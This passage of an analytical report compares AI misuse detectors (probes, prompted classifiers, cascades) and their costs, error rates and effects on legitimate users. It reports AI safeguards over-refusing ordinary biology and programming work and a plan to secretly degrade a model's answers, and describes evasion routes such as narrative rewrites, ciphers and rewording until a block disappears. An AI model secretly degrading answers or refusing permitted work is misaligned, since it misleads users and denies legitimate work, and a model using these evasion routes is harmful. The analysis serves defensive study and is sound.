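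In the study of base models and their successors, probes did clearly better than a classifier that used only the words on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one data set also did not work on another. A developer who moves a probe to a new model or a new group of users therefore has to measure its false alarm rate again, even if the probe needs no retraining.

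More varied training data may help, if it varies in the right ways. Google DeepMind's training set included only 41 attacks that develop over several turns, and the selected probe missed about a quarter of such attacks in testing. Rolling windows keep a harmful passage from being lost in a long prompt, but they don't help the probe detect kinds of attack it wasn't trained to detect.

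## Accuracy and cost side by side, and how cascades combine detectors

Probes cost almost nothing to run, but a developer also needs to know how much less accurate they are than more expensive detectors. In Google DeepMind's cyberattack study, Kramár and colleagues ran their probes and three prompted language models on the same test data. The language models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cheaper Flash and the still cheaper Flash-Lite, all given the same detection prompt.

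The team ranked the detectors by the weighted error described earlier, which penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most. Flash had the lowest error, at 2.04%, followed by Pro at 2.21%, the selected rolling-window probe at 2.64% and Flash-Lite at 3.71%. The probe was over 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models.

### What each detector gets wrong

| | Flash | Pro | Selected probe | Flash-Lite |
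|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Flags ordinary very long prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 14.09% | 6.71% | 6.71% | 25.50% |
| Flags harmless security conversations | 19.67% | 13.11% | 11.48% | 14.75% |
| Misses short, plain attack requests | 8.58% | 16.01% | 8.58% | 11.37% |
| Misses attacks inside very long prompts | 6.06% | 13.42% | 3.03% | 55.41% |
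| Misses attacks that develop over several turns | 13.51% | 20.85% | 26.25% | 27.41% |
| Misses attacks using known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 10.64% | 2.41% | 10.64% |
| Misses attacks rewritten as a narrative | 20.65% | 33.87% | 42.46% | 41.76% |

The probe catches more attacks than Pro, missing an average of 16.5% across the five kinds of attack, compared with 19.0% for Pro. It also does slightly better on harmless security material. Pro has the lower weighted error only because it flags about 0.2% of ordinary traffic, compared with about 1.0% for the probe. These false alarms have a weight of 50, so the extra ones add roughly 0.65 percentage points to the probe's weighted error, while its better results elsewhere subtract only about 0.24. If the weight were below about 18, the probe would have the lower weighted error.

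Flash's lead over Pro is also weak evidence that Flash is the better classifier. Pro flagged less harmless and harmful content alike, so it may simply have a higher threshold for flagging when given the same prompt. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts on the language models. Some reduced false alarms and others reduced missed attacks, but none reduced both. Changing a prompt's wording is therefore a crude way to adjust the threshold, and a different wording might have put Pro ahead.

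Flash-Lite missed over half of the attacks inside very long prompts, while the probe missed 3%. It also did worse than the probe on most other tests. A developer who can't afford to run Flash on all traffic would do better with the probe than with Flash-Lite, the cheapest language model.

The paper overstates the probes' success in two places. The text says that a rolling-window probe scored with the MultiMax method outperforms all the language models, but in the results table that probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. The caption of the opening chart also claims better performance than language models, but the selected probe on its own beats only Flash-Lite. Elsewhere the paper calls its best probes "comparable" to Flash and Pro, which is fairer. It also warns that most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the order of the top three could easily change with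 new test data.

Spending more on every request doesn't reliably make a defence more accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared eleven jailbreak defences and found that the most expensive were those that process a request several times, such as SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt to disrupt attacks. On six open models, SmoothLLM reduced the average share of unsafe questions answered from 18.5% to 16.9%. The questions contained no jailbreaks, so the test doesn't show how well SmoothLLM works against the attacks it was designed for. Self-Defend, which examines the request before the model answers, reduced the share to about 2%, but with one of the models it led to refusals of over half the safe prompts in XSTest.

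### The arithmetic of a cascade

The average cost of a cascade per exchange is

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2,$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the cheap detector, $c_2$ is the cost of the expensive one and $e$ is the escalation rate, the share of exchanges that the cheap detector passes on.

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades at Anthropic. In the earlier one, a small language model screened every exchange and escalated about 10% to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small model cost about a third as much to run as the Haiku classifier. If the Haiku classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

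$$\tfrac13+0.10\times1\approx0.43.$$

The small model accounts for 77% of that, so escalating fewer exchanges would save little. Even with no escalations, the cost would be 0.33.

The production system replaces the small model with a probe. The probe's cost is close to zero and it escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the cascade costs

$$0+0.055\times1=0.055,$$

about an eighth as much. Nearly all of the remaining cost depends on the escalation rate. Halving the rate would halve the cost, and a news story that prompted twice as many suspicious-looking questions would double it.

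The next table compares both cascades with Anthropic's two earlier designs. It shows the compute each design uses relative to the separate input and output classifiers, whose combined compute is set to 100.

| System | Relative computing | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
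| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade starting with a small language model | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe (production) | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cascading explains only part of the 5.4-fold fall from 150 to 27.8. Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated Haiku classifier alone cut costs by a factor of three, mainly because of a more efficient pipeline. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The formula gives 2.3, so the rounded figures don't quite agree. The later fall from 27.8 to 3.5 matches the formula's factor of eight.

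According to Anthropic's announcement, the production system adds about 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper model, because the Haiku classifier costs the same to run whichever model it protects.

There is no sign that the two cascades protect less well, though the vulnerability rates are based on 13, two, five and one successful attacks. Red-teamers found the five vulnerabilities in the earlier cascade in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone.

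The production system refuses 0.050% of queries, which is 140 more refusals per million than the earlier cascade's 0.036%. Some of the difference may come from the traffic, because the systems guarded different Claude models at different times. Anthropic measured the 0.050% in December 2025 through a "shadow deployment", in which the system scored real traffic without acting on its verdicts.

Anthropic also advertised an 87% drop in refusals, which comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase that Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025. That increase was not statistically significant. Compared with the separate input and output classifiers in the table, the drop is about 32%, which is still useful for a system that needs about 3.5% as much computing.

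### What gets lost between the stages

The expensive detector can't catch an attack that never reaches it. If the cheap detector escalates a share $r_1$ of attacks and the expensive one catches a share $r_2$ of those, the cascade's recall is

$$r=r_1r_2.$$

Suppose the first stage of a cascade catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those escalated to it. The cascade then catches 93.1% of attacks, which is lower than either stage's rate. False positive rates multiply in the same way, so the cascade wrongly refuses fewer exchanges. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, but the system refuses only 0.05%, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges. The probe can therefore raise a false alarm on one exchange in twenty without annoying many users.

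The cheap detector can therefore have a low threshold, but a low threshold only helps if the detector gives most attacks at least a slightly raised score. In Majhi and colleagues' cascade, many unfamiliar attacks scored too low to reach the better detector.

An average also describes delay less well than cost, because only escalated exchanges are slowed. If the expensive detector took half a second (an invented figure), a 5.5% escalation rate would add less than 0.03 seconds to the average exchange. About one exchange in eighteen would be half a second slower, nearly always for a harmless request, and the rest would have no added delay.

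### Why a probe and a classifier do better together

For an escalated exchange, Anthropic's system weights the two scores almost equally:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Here each $z$ is a logit, so a positive value means that the detector rates "harmful" as more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −1. The combined logit is 1.75, which is above a threshold of 0, so the system refuses. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −4, the combined logit is −1.25 and the answer continues. When the two disagree, the more confident detector usually determines the outcome.

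Combining detectors in this way is called ensembling. It helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose each detector's logit contains a random error of the same size, and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging the two logits multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls by only 5%. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls by 35%.

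Cunningham and colleagues compared how their detectors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. The Haiku classifier's ranking was less similar to the probe's than to the small language model's. As this would suggest, the Haiku classifier and the probe together let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either alone. Adding the small language model to the Haiku classifier helped only modestly, although it took far more compute than adding the probe.

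The team chose the weights for this comparison on the same attacks it used for the results, which slightly favours the ensembles. Equal weights did nearly as well with the probe, so the effect is probably small.

The probe helps because its scores differ from the Haiku classifier's and it is almost as accurate on this kind of attack. Different scores alone would not be enough. A random number generator's scores have no correlation with the Haiku classifier's, but adding them would make the verdicts worse.

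The paper doesn't establish why the probe makes different mistakes, but a plausible explanation is that it relies on the more capable model's interpretation of the text. The Haiku classifier and the small language model have to interpret the text themselves, and both learned from similar data. Using the more capable model's interpretation may help most with coded messages. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jack Youstra and others that found probes defend better than language models against attacks in cipher.

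The Haiku classifier raised fewer false alarms on harmless scientific requests, perhaps because it can process a technical question through all of its own layers before classifying the details as dangerous or safe.

Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its answers. That may be true, but the red-teaming exchanges in this comparison don't test it, because the attackers were targeting other systems.

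In the same offline test, a cascade that averaged the two logits for escalated exchanges let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier did when it checked every exchange, and the cascade used about a hundredth of the computing. Anthropic chose a more cautious setting for production, where a 5.5% escalation rate reduces computing by a factor of about 18.

### Pass, defer or block

Anthropic's probe can only pass an exchange or escalate it. Google DeepMind's cascade has two thresholds, so the probe can also block a request without asking a language model:

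$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{pass} & \text{if } s\le\tau_1\\ \text{language model decides} & \text{if } \tau_1<s<\tau_2\\ \text{block} & \text{if } s\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the probe's score. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the probe would pass a request that scored 0.1, block one that scored 0.95 and defer one that scored 0.5.

The blocking zone saves very little money on real traffic. Hardly any requests are attacks, so few should score above the upper threshold, and sending those few to the language model would add little to the cost. The zone is more useful for accuracy, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. In the table above, the probe missed 2.41% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.74%. If Flash made the final decision on every suspicious request, it would let through some attacks that the probe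 had flagged with high confidence.

#### Choosing the two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues choose the lower and upper thresholds for deferral separately, instead of using the simpler method of deferring everything within a fixed distance of the probe's normal threshold. They do this because mistakes just below the normal threshold are missed attacks and mistakes just above it are false alarms, which are not equally harmful.

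Their method starts with the language model judging every prompt. It then hands prompts back to the probe, beginning at the two ends of the probe's ranking, where the probe is most confident. If the probe passes the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts, the weighted error changes by

$$L(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\ell_i^{\text{pass}}-\ell_i^{\text{LM}}\right),$$

where $\ell_i^{\text{pass}}$ is the loss from passing prompt $i$ and $\ell_i^{\text{LM}}$ is the loss from following the language model's verdict. A similar sum covers the highest-scoring prompts, which the probe blocks.

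Each term can be negative. If Flash would wrongly flag an ordinary coding question that the probe scores near zero, handing that question to the probe removes an error and saves a call to Flash. Prompts with scores nearer the middle are less favourable, because the probe makes some mistakes on them that Flash would have avoided.

The two ends don't affect each other, so the method can compare the next group of prompts at each end and hand over whichever group adds less error per call saved. Repeating this gives the lowest available error at every level of spending.

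When a budget falls between two settings, a developer could choose between them at random for each request, but an attacker could then resend the same prompt until it met the more lenient setting. Kramár and colleagues show that the setting with the lowest error never needs this randomness.

#### What deferring achieved

The best cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either detector alone. The paper's opening chart shows this cascade deferring 8% of prompts to Flash, while an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Deferring roughly 2% was enough to do better than Flash alone.

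Choosing which prompts to defer makes all the difference. If the probe sent Flash a random 8%, the combined error would be

$$0.92\times2.64\%+0.08\times2.04\%\approx2.59\%,$$

hardly better than the probe's own. The cascade beats both detectors because the deferred prompts include many of the probe's likely mistakes, while the probe corrects some of Flash's.

Flash also worked better than Pro in a cascade at every level of spending, even though the team understated Pro's cost by not counting the reasoning it writes before its verdict.

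These results have wide error bars. The team also plotted the cascades by trying different thresholds on the test data, so the lowest point on the curve probably looks a little better than it would on new data. The test data contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic, so a cascade with the same thresholds could defer a quite different share of inputs in production. The cascade also doesn't solve the problem of attackers who adapt, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

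### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI uses a cascade for biological threats too, but its first detector has an easier task. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the GPT-5 cascade, in which a fast classifier determines only whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines whether the content is dangerous. An immunology student's homework therefore goes to the reasoning model even though it isn't suspicious.

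The system card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks on the web, describes OpenAI's categories for biological content. The most serious category is "biological weaponization", which covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders. "High risk dual use" covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the user might be developing a vaccine. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations that wouldn't directly enable someone to do laboratory work.

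OpenAI uses these categories to train the model, build the automated protections around it and identify accounts for human review. This makes the layers consistent, but it also means they can all miss the same misuse. If the categories leave out a dangerous technique, the model may explain it, the monitor may allow the explanation and the account may never reach a reviewer.

The protections covered all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. On one test set, OpenAI reported that the monitor caught 84% of the harmful material. The model itself avoided harmful answers on 88% and 97% of the prompts in two other sets. If the sets were comparable and the failures independent, only 1.9% or 0.5% of harmful requests would get past both layers:

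$$0.12\times0.16\approx1.9\%,\qquad 0.03\times0.16\approx0.5\%.$$

The real figure is probably higher, because the two layers are unlikely to fail independently.

Unlike a detector that looks for suspicious requests, a topic classifier doesn't have to recognise a new type of jailbreak, as long as the text is still recognisably about biology. An attacker has to hide the subject, for example by calling laboratory reagents food flavourings. Anthropic's first stage looks for harmful exchanges, so it can pass ordinary biology without escalating it, but it is more likely to miss an unfamiliar attack.

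The cost of a topic classifier depends on how common the topic is. If 2% of traffic concerned biology, the reasoning model would check about 2%. Cybersecurity is harder to separate in this way because attack requests resemble ordinary programming and defensive security work. If a topic classifier escalated all programming questions and these made up 30% of traffic, the reasoning model would have to check more than five times the share that Anthropic's probe escalates. (Both shares of traffic are invented.)

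This matters more now that OpenAI also applies its strongest safeguards to cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model, released in March 2026, as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cybersecurity capability.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a check for misbehaviour by the model itself that runs whenever a customer's task involves tools. Filtering by topic wouldn't help here, because a model could exceed its instructions while booking a flight or editing a spreadsheet. OpenAI acknowledges that this monitoring has a "significant compute cost".

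### The methods compared

The last table compares the methods covered so far. The figures come from different tests on different hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. Computing costs are percentages of the cost of running the model that the detector protects, and those for prompted language models are based on the invented prices used earlier.

| Method | Computing | Delay | Changing the rules | Typical failure |
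|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists, patterns and hashes | Almost none | Often under 1 ms | Edit the list | Misses anything new or reworded |
| Word-counting classifiers | Very little, on a CPU | About 3–50 ms | Relabel examples and retrain | Confidently passes unfamiliar attacks |
| Prompted language models | About 7% with a cheap model, 73% with the same model | Up to several seconds with written reasoning | Rewrite the policy, with immediate effect | Misreads a vague policy or obeys instructions planted in the text |
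| Self-assessment | Reportedly under 2% | None, because it doesn't block | Rewrite the instruction, perhaps with some retraining | Trusts an attacker who has already persuaded the model |
| Guard models | One small language model per check | About 50–75 ms, or 800 ms with written reasoning | Usually retrain | Applies a different definition of harm from the customer's |
| Separate classifiers trained from a constitution | About 24% for the 2025 version | Little, because they score the answer as it appears | Edit the rules, generate new data and retrain | Misses harm that is clear only from the request and answer together |
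| Probes | About 0.001% | Almost none | Retrain, often for each new model too | Misses kinds of attack absent from training |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | About 1% | Noticeable only for escalated exchanges | Retrain both parts and reset the thresholds | Misses attacks to which the probe gives a low score |

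## What happens when a detector fires, and what legitimate users lose

Anthropic's production cascade refuses about one query in 2,000. Harmful requests are rare, so many of the refused queries probably came from people who meant no harm. What they lose depends on how the system responds. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe.

| Response | When the system needs a verdict | What a wrongly flagged user loses |
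|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange for review | At any time while a record exists | Some privacy |
| Warn the user | Before or soon after the answer | Very little |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Before the answer starts or while it appears | Some quality, on hard questions |
| Refuse | Before the answer starts | The answer |
| Cut the answer off | While the model is writing | The rest of the answer |
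| End the session | Between two messages | The conversation and the work in it |
| Suspend the account | Hours or days later | All use of the service |
| Report to the authorities | After a person has checked the case | Possibly a great deal, including a police inquiry |

Falling back, refusing and cutting off an answer all need a detector that works in real time. The other responses can happen later, so they can use slower detectors, or cheap ones that are too imprecise for blocking, such as Claude's self-assessment.

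A refusal can also effectively end a session. Anthropic's classifiers read the whole conversation, so a blocked request that stays in the history triggers them again. In their guide for software developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that resending the same request only produces another refusal.

Suspending an account makes more sense after a pattern of behaviour than after a single flag. Anthropic removes users who consistently try to jailbreak Claude, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025).

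Reporting someone to the police is the hardest response to undo. Anthropic reported the customer whom self-assessment had linked to more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse. That many incidents are unlikely to all be false alarms, but if a report were based on a handful of flags, someone would need to read the conversations first.

### Human review and the logs it needs

People can't check every alarm while the user waits. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged one (both figures are invented). A false positive rate of 0.05% would produce 500 false alarms a day, which would take about 42 hours to review, a day's work for five or six people. The 1% rate measured for Claude's self-assessment would produce 10,000, enough to occupy more than 100 reviewers. A company with that many alarms may never review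 the less serious ones.

Reviewers also need stored traffic to examine. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable class of models, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It wanted the logs to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to identify false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to record every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases".

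The logs therefore protect wrongly flagged users to some extent, because a company can hardly correct a false alarm it can't see. But the same store holds everyone else's conversations, which an employee could read, an intruder could steal or a court could demand. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis for corporate customers, warns that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now closely connected. A hospital or law firm that has promised its clients that no outside company will keep their data couldn't use Fable 5 at all.

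Anthropic relaxed the 30-day retention rule within three months. In September, it announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until the launch of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the service that leaves the logs with the customer. The rule still applied to everyone else in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

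### Fable 5 and the fallback to Opus

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because of what it can do in cybersecurity and biology. To make the model available to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's output). At launch, when a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

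Fallback suits dual-use subjects because the user still gets an answer. A student who asks how antibodies work will hardly notice the difference between the two models. Someone planning an attack loses the extra ability that made Fable dangerous, though this only prevents harm if the weaker model's help isn't dangerous too. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, according to the system card for Fable 5.1, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. That is a good result for Fable's classifiers, but Anthropic's testers still counted those attacks as successes.

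The best fallback model depends on the subject. By August, Fable's biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, while its cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, probably because sending them to Opus 5 would only have added a step. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers and hands requests for exploits or penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 blocks distillation requests instead of handing them to another model, perhaps because a weaker model's reasoning is still worth copying.

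Anthropic said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for an individual user could be very different. If 4% of sessions concerned biology or hacking and nearly all of those fell back to another model, the average would stay below 5% while a biologist lost almost all use of Fable. The 5% figure also isn't comparable to the 0.05% of queries that the production cascade refused, because a session can contain many queries and Fable's classifiers cover far more than weapons.

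Users can trigger a fallback without asking about any of these subjects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. After a switch, the rest of the conversation stays on Opus unless the user changes back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either reword the request or send it to a weaker model.

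Fallback to the weaker model is off by default for businesses that build on Claude through the API, and their software has to request it in every call. Without it, the API responds to a blocked request with a refusal and the status code 200, which normally means success. An application that checks only for error codes may treat that refusal as a finished answer. If several AI agents are working on a task and one triggers a classifier, only that agent moves to the weaker model, so the quality of the work can vary within a single job.

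When a classifier fires midway through an answer and fallback is on, the API keeps the text already written and the weaker model, Opus, continues from there. A harmless user therefore gets a complete answer. But Opus may also continue a harmful answer that a stronger model began, so Opus's own safeguards have to detect the problem partway through.

### What biologists and security workers lost

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and got a downgrade. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal response. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that he had triggered the safeguards just by using standard cancer terminology, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range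 of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad and said he couldn't discuss Fable's system card with Fable.

Anthropic had expected complaints because it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The block mattered little to general users, but it removed most of a professional biologist's reason to pay for the stronger model.

Anthropic told people working in security that Fable could help with routine tasks but that they should expect high fallback rates. The classifiers block some techniques that defenders need, such as penetration testing.

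Programmers who did no security work also noticed a loss. In July, users began insisting that Fable 5 had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm showed within a day that the model's weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, while Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. Because the two are the same model, paddo attributes the 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with unrelated tasks. Unless chance explains part of the gap, the safeguards must have intervened on at least 5.1% of the tasks, because each intervention can turn at most one success into a failure. The real share is probably higher, since Opus 4.8 will have solved some of the tasks it was given. If Mythos's success rate on those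 tasks were 40 percentage points higher than Opus's (an invented figure), the share would be about 13%.

It's harder to say how many of those interventions were false alarms, because a broad programming test may include some real security tasks. Anthropic wrote in its note on the results that Opus completed "cybersecurity tasks". Even so, anyone who chooses Fable for a benchmark score should check whether the safeguards were on during the test.

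### Degraded answers that users couldn't see

Anthropic announced a different response to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Fable 5 would give subtly worse answers, and users would not be able to see this (system card, p. 13). Anthropic's examples included building systems to train a model across many computers, designing AI chips and setting up the initial training of a new language model. Understanding AI suggests that Anthropic was worried that rivals, especially in China, would use Claude to build competing models.

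AI researchers objected immediately. Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Critics argued that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities or rely on it for research in the public interest. Lambert also argued more broadly that a model is itself misaligned if it becomes less intelligent without telling its user. Late on Wednesday evening, one day after the launch, Anthropic gave in and said it would send these requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user.

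The measurement objection is especially strong. A researcher who gets a bad answer from a secretly degraded model can't tell whether the model is weak at the task, the question was badly worded or a classifier fired. A session with degraded answers would also have counted among the 95% or more that involved no fallback. Secret interventions also remove the developer's best source of information about false alarms, because users can't report what they don't know about.

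Visible fallback is the better choice here, even though secrecy makes evasion harder. People who are wrongly flagged can see what happened and take their question elsewhere, while a secretly degraded answer could end up in their code or published results. However, an attacker who sees a notice knows that the classifier has fired and can change a few words and try again until the notice disappears. The API also names the category that caused the block. To get the same protection with a visible response, a developer may have to lower the threshold so that slightly reworded requests still trigger the classifier, which causes more false positives.

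Anthropic has since found a way to rely less on detection for this problem. While training Fable 5.2, released in November, it limited the model's improvement at some tasks that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. The company says the model is about as good as Opus 5.5 on those tasks. Limiting the capability produces no false alarms, but it withholds the improvement from everyone, including the academics who complained in June.

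### Who pays for a blocked request

At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for a request that a classifier blocked before the model wrote anything. If the classifier stopped the model partway through its answer, the customer paid for the input and the text written so far. Anthropic charged separately for the fallback model's answer, at that model's price.

Moving a long conversation to another model can be expensive because the new model has to process everything from the beginning. Anthropic normally charges 1.25 or 2 times the basic input price to process text and store the results for reuse. After a fallback to Opus, it charges only 10% of the basic price, as if Opus had already processed the conversation. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the customer pays the basic price of 10,000 tokens instead of at least 125,000. Developers who handle the fallback in their own software have to claim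 this discount within five minutes.

By September 2026, Anthropic had begun charging for requests that its classifiers block before any output if they concern biology, distillation or the development of frontier models. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage remain free. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it chose the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

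Charging for blocked requests makes sense against people who send huge numbers of requests, such as those trying to copy the model, but it does less to deter someone looking for a jailbreak. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens each cost $200, which a well-funded attacker can easily afford. A biologist whose harmless request includes 100,000 tokens of research papers could pay $1 for the blocked request and then pay again for the Opus answer. The amount is small, but it is odd to charge customers for the developer's mistake, even a rare one.

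### Challenging a block

Someone who thinks a block is wrong can reword the message, send it to a weaker model or use the "Send feedback" button. Anthropic uses this feedback to narrow its classifiers, so it may help people who ask similar questions later. But neither of Anthropic's support pages on blocked requests describes a way to have a person reconsider the decision.

This is reasonable for a single question, because rewording it takes seconds and a review could take days. It is much less satisfactory for people whose normal work keeps triggering the classifiers. Anthropic directs them to its verification programmes, where they can ask for different rules instead of contesting each block.

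A user whose account is suspended can't reword a request or switch to another model, so the only remedy is for a person to reconsider the case. That person needs to see the conversations that led to the suspension, which is another reason to keep some logs, at least until the appeal period ends.

### The August retraining and later updates

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution with much more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and generated new training data from the revised rules. It had also checked that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research.

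The announcement divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. At launch, the classifier blocked the first two groups and a large part of the third, which served as a safety margin. The retraining shrank that margin. Raising the threshold alone would also have shrunk it, but would have let more harmful requests through.

In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should now get answers from Fable to questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic considers Fable unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

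In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it described the same update as reducing how often the safeguards fire on *harmless* requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a different measure. A working virologist may have seen almost no improvement under either measure, because most of the improvement concerns questions that virologists rarely need to ask. The August announcement gives no figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't check whether it reduced false alarms by letting more harmful requests through.

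When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities. Writing exploits, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for flaws remained blocked. The change helps defenders who need to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the classifier became more accurate.

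Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early tests on three of Anthropic's products, its safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Those figures also give a rough idea of which safeguards people ran into most. If every block had belonged to one of these two subjects, and a share $c$ of the old blocks concerned cybersecurity, then

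$$0.60c+0.40(1-c)=0.55,$$

which gives $c=0.75$. So about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks would have concerned cybersecurity. The true share will be a little different, because the published figures are rounded and there are other kinds of block.

If the successive reductions can be multiplied, cybersecurity blocks have fallen to about 16% of their June level ($0.4\times0.4$) and biology blocks to about 9% ($0.15\times0.6$). Both figures are only approximate because the tests covered different products. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* also shows the remaining loss in performance on one test of scientific computing, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

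### The argument over blocking broadly at launch

In 2025, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse. A year later it had changed its mind about keeping its safeguards narrow, partly because of concern about well-funded groups and partly because its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for this. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

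A classifier can't separate legitimate research from harmful work by looking for dangerous materials, because both can involve them. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic argues that people with harmful aims know this and can make their work look like ordinary research, so a narrow classifier would miss some of them.

The company also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Thezvi argues similarly from the user's side that nobody was going to offer the public an unrestricted Mythos, so the alternative to falling back to Opus in 5% of sessions was using Opus in all of them. On this view, even biologists lost nothing in June, since they still had Opus for flagged requests and got Fable for everything else.

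That is a good argument, but it compares the launch only with having no Fable at all. A narrower classifier was also possible, and Anthropic had one two months later. Such a quick improvement suggests that the launch could have been safe without blocking most questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic may not have known how to allow those questions without also allowing something dangerous, and rewriting the rules took time. But someone could have tested the classifier before the launch on a few hundred school biology questions, quite possibly including "What is protein?"

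Blocking also affects some legitimate users more than others. Professional researchers in biology and medicine still can't get Fable's help with their work, even though Anthropic believes AI can do the most good in those fields. Broad blocking is easier to defend as a temporary measure than as a permanent one, and for virology and drug design it has so far lasted from June to November.

### Different rules for verified users

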